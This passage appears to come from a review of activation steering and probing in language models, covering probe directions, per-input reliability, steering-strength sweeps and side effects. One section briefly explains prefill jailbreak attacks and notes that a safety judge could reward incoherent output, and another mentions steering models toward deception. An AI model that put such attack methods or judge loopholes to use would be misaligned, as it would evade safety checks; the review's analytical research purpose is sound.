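These experiments used much smaller edits than are usual in practice. The limit on KL divergence was between 0.0013 and 0.0028, while the best edit on TruthfulQA in 2023 reached 0.27 on web text, roughly a hundred times as much. Raising the limit fourfold did not change the conclusion, but the ranking of directions at practical strengths is less certain.

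### Restricting probes to directions that affect the output

Another approach is to measure which directions affect later layers and train the probe only on those, instead of moving it towards the difference of means. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) does this by calculating how a small step along each direction changes the logits. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so the paper defines a direction's capacity as the standard deviation of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

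In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Differences of means for 50 concepts had 26% more capacity than probe weights of the same length, which in turn had 38% more than random directions. Much of the information a probe uses may therefore lie along directions that have little effect on later layers.

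To build what they call a causal probe, Shafran and Geva average the sensitivity of the output over many texts and keep the 128 directions with the largest effect. They then train a linear probe as usual but project its weights back onto these directions after every training step. In the two-coordinate example, if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a probe restricted to that coordinate classifies correctly 69% of the time instead of 75%, but patching through it adds (1, 0), which raises the first coordinate by 1 instead of the unrestricted probe's 0.42.

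The loss of accuracy was similarly small in the real models, with a median classification accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. For steering, a language model scored the text on fluency and on how strongly it expressed the concept. The median improvement in the combined score was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, with the largest gains in early and middle layers.

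This is good evidence that ordinary probes rely partly on directions that are useless for steering. It is weaker evidence for adopting causal probes, because they often performed about the same as a difference of means, which takes far less computation. High capacity also means only that an edit changes the output, possibly in ways unrelated to the concept.

### Whether better prediction implies a larger effect

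*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) examsines whether a direction that predicts capitulation more accurately also has more influence on it. A model capitulates when it gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of means between cases in which it gave in and cases in which it held firm on the same question, then measured how well this direction separated the two outcomes on held-out questions. They used the same direction for prediction and editing, so the covariance gap does not affect this comparison.

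Before data collection, the study set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for a usable direction. No model below 7 billion parameters reached this, though most of these smaller models exceeded a threshold based on shuffled labels. The study then ablated the direction in only three models, removing the activation's component along it at every layer. For a linear probe without an offset, this is the same as patching the reading to zero.

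| Model | AUROC | Change in capitulation, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen-7B, ablation reduced the rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not statistical significance, predicts its causal relevance.

The second half of that conclusion is plausible, since a significant result shows only that a direction carries some information. The first half rests on a single positive case. The three models differ in size and family as well as in AUROC, and the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen-7B. Qwen-14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a fourth case, but the researchers postponed its ablation to stay within their budget. The Llama test was also weakened because 13% of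 the model's answers degenerated into repetition both with and without the edit.

### Using a probe before an edit

If a probe is accurate on held-out examples, an experimenter can infer that the concept is linearly readable at that layer, at least for inputs like those in the data. The experimenter needs further evidence to infer that the probe's weights will make a good steering vector. One quick check is to compute the cosine between the weights and the difference of means from the same activations. If the cosine is close to 1, the choice between the two directions hardly matters. If it is low, most of an edit along the weights will move activations in directions other than the average difference associated with the concept. The experimenter can then try both directions and a random one, adjusting the strengths so that all three have the same side effect on unrelated text.

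A probe may be more useful for deciding where and when to edit. Li and colleagues scored 42.3% when they edited only the heads with the most accurate probes and 35.4% when they edited every head, though the side effects were again unequal. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to flag questions that a model would probably get wrong, and steered along the difference of means only on those questions. They compared this with steering on every question at a strength that lost as many correct answers. Among the errors where the model's answers varied, selective steering raised abstention by 29 percentage points in Llama, compared with 25 for steering on every question. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. Selective steering with the probe met the standard they had set in advance only in Qwen. Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token,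 which requires no probe, met it only in Llama.

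## Tests of one steering vector across many inputs and concepts

A few striking completions cannot show that a steering vector works on every input. An average over many prompts is only slightly better evidence, because a vector with a good average effect can still have the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the inputs.

### The original demonstrations in GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues printed completions to illustrate activation addition and listed some vectors that failed. Their larger measurements on GPT-2-XL used one vector, the activation for the prompt "weddings" minus the activation for a blank prompt. They added it at layer 16 with a strength of 1, except where they varied the layer.

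One test compared how well a model predicted 300,000 web documents with and without a steering vector for weddings. Half of the documents contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The vector improved predictions on documents about weddings, and the improvement grew with the share of wedding words. Predictions on unrelated documents stayed about as good as before. A token-by-token comparison of average log-probabilities on 500 of the documents checked whether the gain came from the right words. The tokens that gained most were mainly about weddings, while those that lost most had no common theme and changed less. On 29,774 factual sentences with a missing word, the vector made almost no difference to how often the right word was among the model's top guesses.

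So the vector had a specific effect and did little damage. These measurements are weaker evidence that it was reliable, because the results on web text are averages over many documents, and the success rate of more than 90% at layer 6 comes from 200 completions of a single prompt, "I went up to my friend and said". A topic is also easy to steer toward, since the text only has to mention weddings.

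### Measuring the effect on each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them taken from questions that a language model had written to test other models' behaviour. Each item offers two answers, labelled A and B, one of which fits the behaviour being tested. In many datasets the answers are just "Yes" and "No". To compute the steering vector, they took the activations at the answer token when the prompt ends with the fitting answer, subtracted the activations when it ends with the other answer, and averaged the differences.

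On each test question, Tan and colleagues added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the fitting answer minus the logit of the other. They fitted a straight line to these values and called its slope the steerability. This slope estimates s(h), the slope in the proportional-response assumption, for one input. A strength of 1 adds the average difference between the two answers, so these edits are about as large as ordinary differences, and the range assumption is unlikely to explain failures here.

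The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset included some negative slopes, which meant the vector made the fitting answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes. Most slopes for questions about whether a model accepts correction clustered around a high median, while those for questions about preferring immediate rewards formed two clusters. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was negative, as in the earlier example of the negated adjective.

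Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Some datasets were easier to steer when the answer that fit the concept was A and others when it was B, and there was a general but uneven tendency to favour "Yes". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, which removes the average difference between A and B from the vector, but later layers may still respond to the rest of the vector by favouring one letter. A model's ordinary preference for the letter A would not produce this result, because it shifts the log-odds equally at every steering strength and so does not change the slope.

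Suppose one unit of a vector raises the fitting answer by 0.5 relative to the other answer and also raises A by 1 relative to B. The slope is then 1.5 when A fits and −0.5 when B fits. If B fits in half the questions, the vector shifts those questions away from the fitting answer, even though its intended effect is the same for all of them. In some of the real datasets, the A/B labels explained a large part of the variance in the slopes, but in many others they left most of it unexplained.

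Tan and colleagues also tested vectors computed with one prompt after changing the system prompt or the user's message, for example by adding an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Datasets that steered well with the original prompt usually steered well with the new one, but the effect was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

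### Agreement among the training pairs

The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so the cause may lie in the datasets. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 multiple-choice datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They computed each vector from 250 training examples, added it at a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. On about a third of all test questions, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable dataset to 50% for the least reliable.

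Steering reliability depended on how closely the activation differences from the training pairs agreed in direction. Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences. In the datasets that steered best, the differences pointed in roughly the same direction as the mean. In the worst datasets they were scattered, and some were at right angles to the mean.

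An invented example with four pairs shows how disagreement can cause failures. The pairs' differences average to v = (1, 0). Suppose each input responds to movement along its own difference d, so adding v changes its log-odds by v·d.

| Difference d | Cosine between d and v | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 0.99 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, −1) | −0.89 | −2 |

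The vector fits only the pair in the top row, whose long difference dominates the mean. It has no effect on two inputs and moves another backwards. The pairs in the earlier example differed by (2, −2), (2, 2) and (2, 0). Their mean difference is (2, 0), and the same calculation gives a change of 4 for every input.

In the four-pair example, the average change is still positive, at 1, and it could not have been negative. Because v is the average of d over the pairs, the average of v·d is v·v, or ‖v‖². Under this simple model of the response, a difference of means always has a positive average effect on its own training pairs, even if their differences point in very different directions. A positive average is therefore weak evidence that the inputs share a direction.

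Braun and colleagues also projected the activations onto the line through the two class means. The two classes formed tight, separate clusters on this line for behaviours that steered well, but overlapped for the others. Separation and agreement were correlated with each other, and both were associated with larger average effects and fewer backward effects.

The link with effect size may be partly arithmetic. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so their mean is shorter and a strength of 1 makes a smaller edit. The backward effects need another explanation, because shortening a vector does not reverse the effect of a small edit.

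Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, concludes that a single added vector is too simple to approximate the often nonlinear way in which models represent behaviours. The data do not establish this, because they compare only two values, an answer that fits the behaviour and one that does not, and so could not reveal a curve. The scattered differences do show that no single displacement fits every question, so the same-vector assumption fails. The same scatter would appear if a dataset mixed two behaviours that each had its own straight direction.

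### Which properties predict success in newer models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets cover personas, truthfulness and safety. They compared four properties of the training activations with the slope of the average response on test questions.

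The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

which is the squared distance between the two class means divided by the total variance within the classes. Its correlation with the slope was between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. Agreement among the pairs did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. A measure of how easily random projections keep the two classes apart reached 0.47 to 0.76. The number of dimensions that the differences effectively occupy was a poor predictor, at 0.16 to 0.39. For the signal-to-noise ratio, the correlation across all models was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance, and it stayed at 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset or for the layer. These results concern the average slope, so a dataset with a high ratio could still contain inputs that move backwards.

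Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran a simulation to find out what the signal-to-noise ratio detects. Networks may store more features than they have dimensions, in which case the features' directions must overlap (superposition). Each simulated activation was the sum of a multiple of one target direction and random multiples of a few other features' directions. They computed the difference of means and compared it with the known target direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the two. Its correlation was only −0.33 with the number of other active features and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features.

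At least in the simulation, a low ratio is thus a sign that the difference of means has missed the right direction. The simulated concept is linear by construction, so a dataset can look unsteerable by these measures even when its concept is perfectly linear. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence from real models is correlational and that they tested only multiple-choice questions.

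### Sensitive directions and inputs that start too far away

All these accounts attribute the problem to how activations are arranged at the edited layer. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the later layers instead. They estimated how sharply the model's loss on a chosen target word curves as the steering vector changes, and selected the 15 directions in which it curves most. These directions contained 1% to 5% of the squared length of a typical difference-of-means vector, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected for 15 random directions out of about 4,000.

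Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, flattery, toxicity and refusal. Steering with only the sensitive part of the vector gave the wrong result on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Subtracting that part barely changed the vector (its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97), yet the generated text scored better in all 25 conditions.

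Their rate of wrong results is not comparable with the earlier rates because it counts inputs on which an unwanted word is still more probable than the target word after the edit. Some of these inputs may have moved in the right direction, but not far enough. The improvement in generated text is better evidence because it does not depend on that definition. If other researchers confirm this improvement, a small contaminating part of the vector causes much of the unreliability, and without that part, the vector may still lie along a single straight direction.

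The same caution applies to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which sorts failed edits into types. In the most common type, which accounts for 30% to 90% of failures across three groups of tests, the prompt's activations have a negative component along the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for those prompts. But it counts an edit as failed whenever the target word does not become the most probable one, so an input that starts far on the negative side could respond normally and still count as a failure. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the network was highly sensitive to perturbation, which is consistent with Azizi and colleagues' account.

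### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Multiple-choice tests compare two logits, but people who steer a model usually want it to write text. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on open-ended text at a much larger scale. They sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders had found in these models. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break activations down into many rarely active parts. For each concept, the training data had 72 responses that expressed it and 72 that did not.

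To test a method, Wu and colleagues gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions per concept. They used five to choose the steering strength and the other five to evaluate the result. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while a single 0 makes the overall score 0. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a response that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0.

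Prompting the model to include the concept scored highest, and fine-tuning came next. Differences of means scored well below both, although they were among the best methods for detecting a concept in text. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than differences of means at both tasks. The models could express these concepts when prompted, so the weaker steering results do not mean that they lacked the ability.

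One kind of steering vector did compete with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains the vector by gradient descent on two objectives: its dot product with an activation should indicate whether the concept is present, and adding it should make the positive responses more probable. During testing, they added this vector in the same way as the difference of means, so the two methods differed only in the vector. A vector trained solely to make the positive responses more probable was not competitive. So for many of these concepts, a single direction can steer far better than the difference of means does.

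### What a successful edit proves

Turner and colleagues considered a successful edit stronger evidence of linear features than an accurate probe, because it shows that the model uses the information. Such an edit shows that later layers respond to some part of the vector, on the inputs tested and at the strength used, but not that the vector is the model's own direction for the concept, since other vectors may work equally well. When Braun and colleagues changed how they wrote the training prompts, for example by adding instructions or worked examples, the vectors for the same dataset had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but steered about equally well.

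*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a first-order argument for why this happens. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, adding αv changes the logits by about αJv. Adding any vector u with Ju = 0 to v leaves αJv unchanged. For example, if an activation has two components and the later layers respond only to the first, steering with (1, 0) and (1, 5) has the same effect. J depends on the input, so the argument works across many inputs only for directions u where Ju = 0 for all of them. It is plausible that there are many such directions, because Shafran and Geva measured that most of the effect on the output came from about 1% of the dimensions.

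Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their argument. They tested five traits in two models, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector. This changed the classifiers' ratings by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But if the steering vector has a length of 5, for example, the addition turns it by only 11 degrees, so little change should be expected. They also compared the difference of means with the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, and steering with either gave similar ratings. They present this as a striking case of different vectors having equivalent effects. However, if the response is at all linear, vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have largely opposite effects, so neither may have changed the sentiment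 much.

In a more extreme case, Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started with a vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model, respond to ordinary requests with code. G-W then used optimisation to search for a second vector at right angles to the first that, when added at layer 8, produced nearly the same activations at layer 16, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and about 800 of the resulting vectors still made it write code.

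Vectors at right angles can share an effect. For example, adding either (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises the first number by 1. But 800 vectors at right angles to each other cannot all lie close to one common direction, because the squares of their cosines with any direction add up to at most 1. If the cosines are equal, none can exceed 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors partly made up for this with a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 stopped producing code. At a length of 20, a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation 0.7 along the common direction. The original vector, at a length of 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to move it equally far. So even if one "true" code direction exists, the vector that revealed the behaviour could be almost at right angles to it.

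Length also affected a test of whether the vectors' effects combine. Averages of the vectors produced code when Jacob G-W rescaled them to the original length. Before rescaling, the average of the first 20 had not produced code, which seemed to show that the effects do not combine. A commenter objected that the average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√n. For 20 vectors that is about 4.5, and the individual vectors already fail to produce code at length 7.

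The objection preserves the idea that the vectors work together, but only by giving up proportional response. If the log-odds changed linearly, adding the average of the vectors would produce the average of their effects, and no rescaling would be necessary. The vectors are therefore evidence of a nonlinear response at a length of 20, in one small model and judged largely by reading its outputs. They also show that an experimenter who finds a vector that reliably produces a behaviour may have found one of hundreds that do so.

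### Poor training pairs or nonlinear concepts

The unreliability is compatible with concepts having linear directions, because the training pairs could be at fault. Tan and colleagues suggest that their datasets may have been too small or of low quality. They also suggest that a model may not represent some behaviours linearly, or may represent what the experimenter calls one behaviour as several.

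A shortage of example pairs is unlikely to be the main reason a third of the test questions moved backwards. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples varied a lot, but with 200 to 500 examples, a new draw gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The vectors in this test came from 250 examples, so more examples of the same kind would hardly have changed them.

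More data cannot correct a fault that all the pairs share. Changing the format of the prompts did not make the vectors more reliable, but all seven formats used the same questions, so a fault in the questions would have affected every format. The same datasets were difficult in both of Tan and colleagues' models, but this could result either from badly written questions or from behaviours that language models in general represent nonlinearly.

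The comparison between ReFT-r1 and the difference of means separates the explanations better, because both methods used the same examples and the same form of edit. Where the trained vector succeeded and the difference of means failed, a usable direction existed but averaging missed it. Azizi and colleagues improved the vector by removing a small part of it, which supports the same conclusion. However, neither experiment shows what share of inputs the improved vector moves backwards relative to no edit. Many concepts in AxBench are also closer to topics than to the attitudes in the multiple-choice datasets.

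To test the defence, an experimenter could take a dataset in which steering moves nearly half the inputs opposite to the intended direction, train the best possible single vector on some of the questions, and count how often it reverses on the rest. If the reversals mostly disappeared, the difference of means would have caused them. If they remained, the experimenter could sort the questions into groups and train a vector for each. If those vectors worked, the dataset had mixed several behaviours, each with a usable direction, but if they also failed, a nonlinear representation would be more likely.

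## Measurements of behaviour and text quality as steering strength rises

Most of the multiple-choice tests used edits about as large as the ordinary difference between two answers. To test larger edits, experimenters run a strength sweep, in which they keep the vector, layer and prompts fixed, generate text at a series of strengths, and score the results. The edit is useful only up to the strength at which the trait stops growing or the text stops making sense.

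### Why three scores can disagree

A trait score, usually assigned by a language model acting as judge, measures how strongly the text shows the intended behaviour. A fluency or coherence score measures how well the text reads. A benchmark score measures how many questions the steered model answers correctly on a standard test unrelated to the trait.

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards weddings and asks it how to boil an egg. The answer "Every bride deserves a perfect wedding breakfast" scores well for the trait and for fluency, but doesn't answer the question. The answer "wedding bride wedding wedding" is not fluent, yet a judge that checks only for wedding words may give it full marks for the trait. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the same steered model may still pick the right letter, because such tests often compare only the logits of the possible answers and don't require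 the model to write a sentence.

A benchmark can also reveal damage that the trait score misses. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small model, to refuse more requests lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning, even though it refused none of the benchmark questions.

### What counts as a large edit

The size of an edit depends on both the coefficient α and the length of the steering vector. Activations also vary in length, and usually grow longer with depth as the layers add to the residual stream. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) gives typical activation lengths in Gemma-2-2B of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24.

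A more informative unit is the length of the edit as a share of the activation's length:

r = |α|·‖v‖ / ‖h‖

With a vector of length 5 and α = 8, the edit has a length of 40. This is 50% of an activation of length 80, but 20% of one of length 200.

The share also determines how far the edit turns the activation. If v is at right angles to h, an edit of 50% turns the activation by 27 degrees, one of 100% by 45 degrees and one of 200% by 63 degrees. The later layers normalise their input, so they respond mainly to its direction. Normalisation shrinks the original activation's contribution to 89%, 71% and 45% of its former size in these three cases. In the Eiffel Tower Llama experiment, Hugging Face user dlouapre found that the best strength was about half the length of a layer's typical activation, and that the usable range around it was narrow.

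However, the range assumption concerns differences between natural activations, which can be much smaller than the activations themselves. For example, the natural activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) each have a length of about 100 but differ by only 2. Adding (0, 10) to either one is an edit of about 10% of its length, but five times the distance between the two. To judge whether an edit is large, an experimenter therefore needs to compare it with both the length of the activations and the distances between them.

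### Early searches for a usable range

Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first systematic sweeps of steering strength in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. They tested 31 strengths, from −128 to 128 for Llama 2 and from −512 to 512 for Mistral. They took directions for truthfulness, humour, creativity and other concepts from three kinds of linear probe, and edited between 8 and 32 layers at once. To measure how much steering damaged the model, they calculated its perplexity on 128 well-written conversations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, and a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

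At high strengths the models produced what von Rütte and colleagues call "gibberish". For each concept's best configuration, they report the largest strength that kept perplexity below 10. This was 4 for creativity and 6 for humour in Llama 2's chat version, and 32 for truthfulness and 96 for quality in Mistral. These limits vary so much that a coefficient that works in one experiment is a poor guide to what will work in another. Because the configurations differ in model, probe and number of layers, the limits are not evidence that steering for humour inherently degrades text at lower strengths than steering for quality.

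After each addition, von Rütte and colleagues rescaled the activation to its original length. The models still broke down, so abnormal length cannot be the only cause. An activation of normal length can still point in a direction that no ordinary text would produce.

They also found that the measured effect of steering depends on which trait the judge scores. They had trained one set of probes on appropriate behaviour, defined as helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Steering along this direction made the model comply more or refuse more regardless of the request. The effect was one of the strongest in the study when judged on compliance, but weak when judged on appropriateness.

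In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) studied how steering degrades a model's performance in ordinary use. They tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safety training. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. Their steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for safe and harmful responses, and they added it at layers 2 to 22. They measured quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups.

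| Size of multiplier | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Prefill attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |

Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.75 produced most of the protection against prefill attacks and most of the loss in quality. Stickland and colleagues write that losing one point on MT-Bench is in some cases roughly equivalent to halving the computation used for pre-training. By that rough measure, the strongest edit lowered quality by the equivalent of almost two halvings.

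The protection may be smaller than the table suggests. The judge for the ordinary jailbreaks had instructions to count nonsense as entirely harmless, so a model can get a better safety score by losing the ability to write coherently.

Stickland and colleagues then retrained the model, steering it with vectors for other concepts, so that steering would change its answers to harmless requests as little as possible. At a multiplier of 0.75, the retrained model resisted attacks as well as the original and scored 5.17 on MT-Bench instead of 4.67, though most of the loss from steering remained. The improvement supports their view that steering does damage partly because the network never encountered the activations it produces during training.

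In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), researchers at Anthropic looked for a range of strengths that would reduce social bias without harming a model's abilities. They describe a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5, where steering did not significantly affect the capabilities they tested. One feature, which they associate with neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little loss of capability. The appendix, by Durmus and colleagues (2024), includes the model's completions at different steering factors. The limit of 5 is in units specific to those features, so it does not apply to other vectors.

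### A sweep over fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, ran the same sweep on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style rules such as writing in capitals. They added a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

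The trait score typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. A minority of traits, mostly concerning format or style, benefited from stronger steering. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance. When Bas and Novak asked a model to adopt the behaviour instead of steering it, coherence was about 88 and relevance was 78.6 or 82.4, depending on the model.

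The description of the vectors implies that a strength of 1 adds the full average difference between the two sets of prompts, so the tested strengths range from one to twenty times that difference. The decline over this range is direct evidence of a limit to useful steering, but the sweep did not test smaller edits, where a proportional response is most likely.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found S-shaped curves, which level off without falling. This may be partly because their judge accepted nonsense that contained related words, whereas Bas and Novak's judge rated whether a response showed the trait. Deception, for example, is hard to recognise in a string of repeated words. Scores for the same outputs could therefore level off under the first judge's instructions but fall under the second's.

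A gradual decline in the average can also hide abrupt failures. If ten prompts each lose all coherence at a different whole-number strength from 1 to 10, average coherence falls by the same amount at every step, even though each prompt fails abruptly. A user steering one conversation therefore cannot rely on the average curve to tell when it is close to failing.

Bas and Novak give inconsistent accounts of which kinds of behaviour respond best to steering. In their description of the sweep, stock characters and style rules reach the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peak lower and decline earlier. In their comparison with prompting, personality traits score highest under steering, at 90.8, followed by misaligned behaviour at 71.3 and stock characters at 67.1. They do not explain the discrepancy. Public figures do worst in both accounts, averaging 51.4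 under steering and 89.1 when the same model was given an instruction instead.

They conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. The low score for public figures fits this explanation. But imitating Marie Curie convincingly also requires coherent text over several sentences, and steering reduced coherence in every category, so the loss of coherence alone may explain the low score.

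Bas and Novak also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors computed from more examples worked at higher strengths, which they attribute to less noise in the vector. Part of the effect may simply be due to these vectors being shorter. Noise adds length to a difference of means, and Bas and Novak report that the difference became smaller as they added examples. If the vector from a few examples has a length of 8 and the one from many has a length of 5, then a strength of 5 with the first and a strength of 8 with the second both move the activation by 40. The peak would shift to a higher coefficient even if the best size of edit stayed the same.

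### How much strength individual features need

Khan and colleagues measured the steering strength required to produce the same effect with each of several hundred vectors. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into rarely active parts called features. Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation.

To study refusal, Khan and colleagues selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. They steered with each feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points.

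| Model and layer | Depth in the network | Features that never reached the threshold | Median strength for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 | 5 |

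Features tended to need less strength if their directions were close to those of many other features. Khan and colleagues measured this crowding as the average cosine between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbours. In the Gemma models, its rank correlation with the required strength was between −0.29 and −0.55. This range excludes layer 24 of the smaller model and all features that never reached the threshold. The correlation was weaker in Llama, at about −0.2, and absent among the responsive features of a fourth model, Qwen3-8B. Crowding helped to rank features by the strength they needed, but hardly predicted the strength for any one feature.

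The likely reason is that adding one direction also moves the activation along similar ones. If two features have a cosine of 0.4, adding the first at a strength of 10 also moves the activation by 4 along the second. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed about 3.4 times as strongly towards refusal as the neighbours of the other features. Much of the effect of an edit that seems to act through one feature may therefore come from neighbouring features.

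The experiment also provides an informal test of whether the refusal rate rises in proportion to α. If it did, the increase at α = 1 would determine the strength needed for a 10-point increase. For example, a feature that added 5 points at α = 1 would add 10 at α = 2. In one Gemma-2-2B condition, the correlation between the increase at α = 1 and the required strength was only −0.34, weaker than the correlation for crowding. This suggests that the response is not proportional, but the evidence is not strong, because a refusal rate is a share of answers rather than a log-odds, and rephrasing the prompts alone changed it by 3 to 4 points.

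So many outputs degenerated at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute the degeneration to longer activations at that layer (188 instead of 75), which made the same grid of coefficients apply about 2.5 times as much force.

This explanation is incomplete. Their formula adds only α times the feature's direction. If the direction has a length of one, a strength of 3 is 4% of the activation's length at layer 22 and 1.6% at layer 24, so the edits at layer 24 should have been gentler. The explanation makes sense only if they also multiplied each edit by the activation's length. The edits would then be 2.5 times as long at layer 24, but a strength of 3 would be three times the activation's length at both layers. The edit is not larger relative to the activation at layer 24 in either case, so relative size cannot explain why the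 later layer failed.

### Side effects across 23 methods

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2 with up to 500 concepts. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. One covers how clearly the text expresses the concept, eleven cover side effects, and three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. The side-effect measures are relevance to the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, ability to follow formal instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

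The suite plots side effects against how strongly the concept is expressed instead of against α, because the methods' coefficients have no common scale. The grid of coefficients ended at 5 for differences of means, 50 for RePS and 500 for ODESteer. To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divided each of the eleven losses by the range of its scale and averaged the results, so a value of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale.

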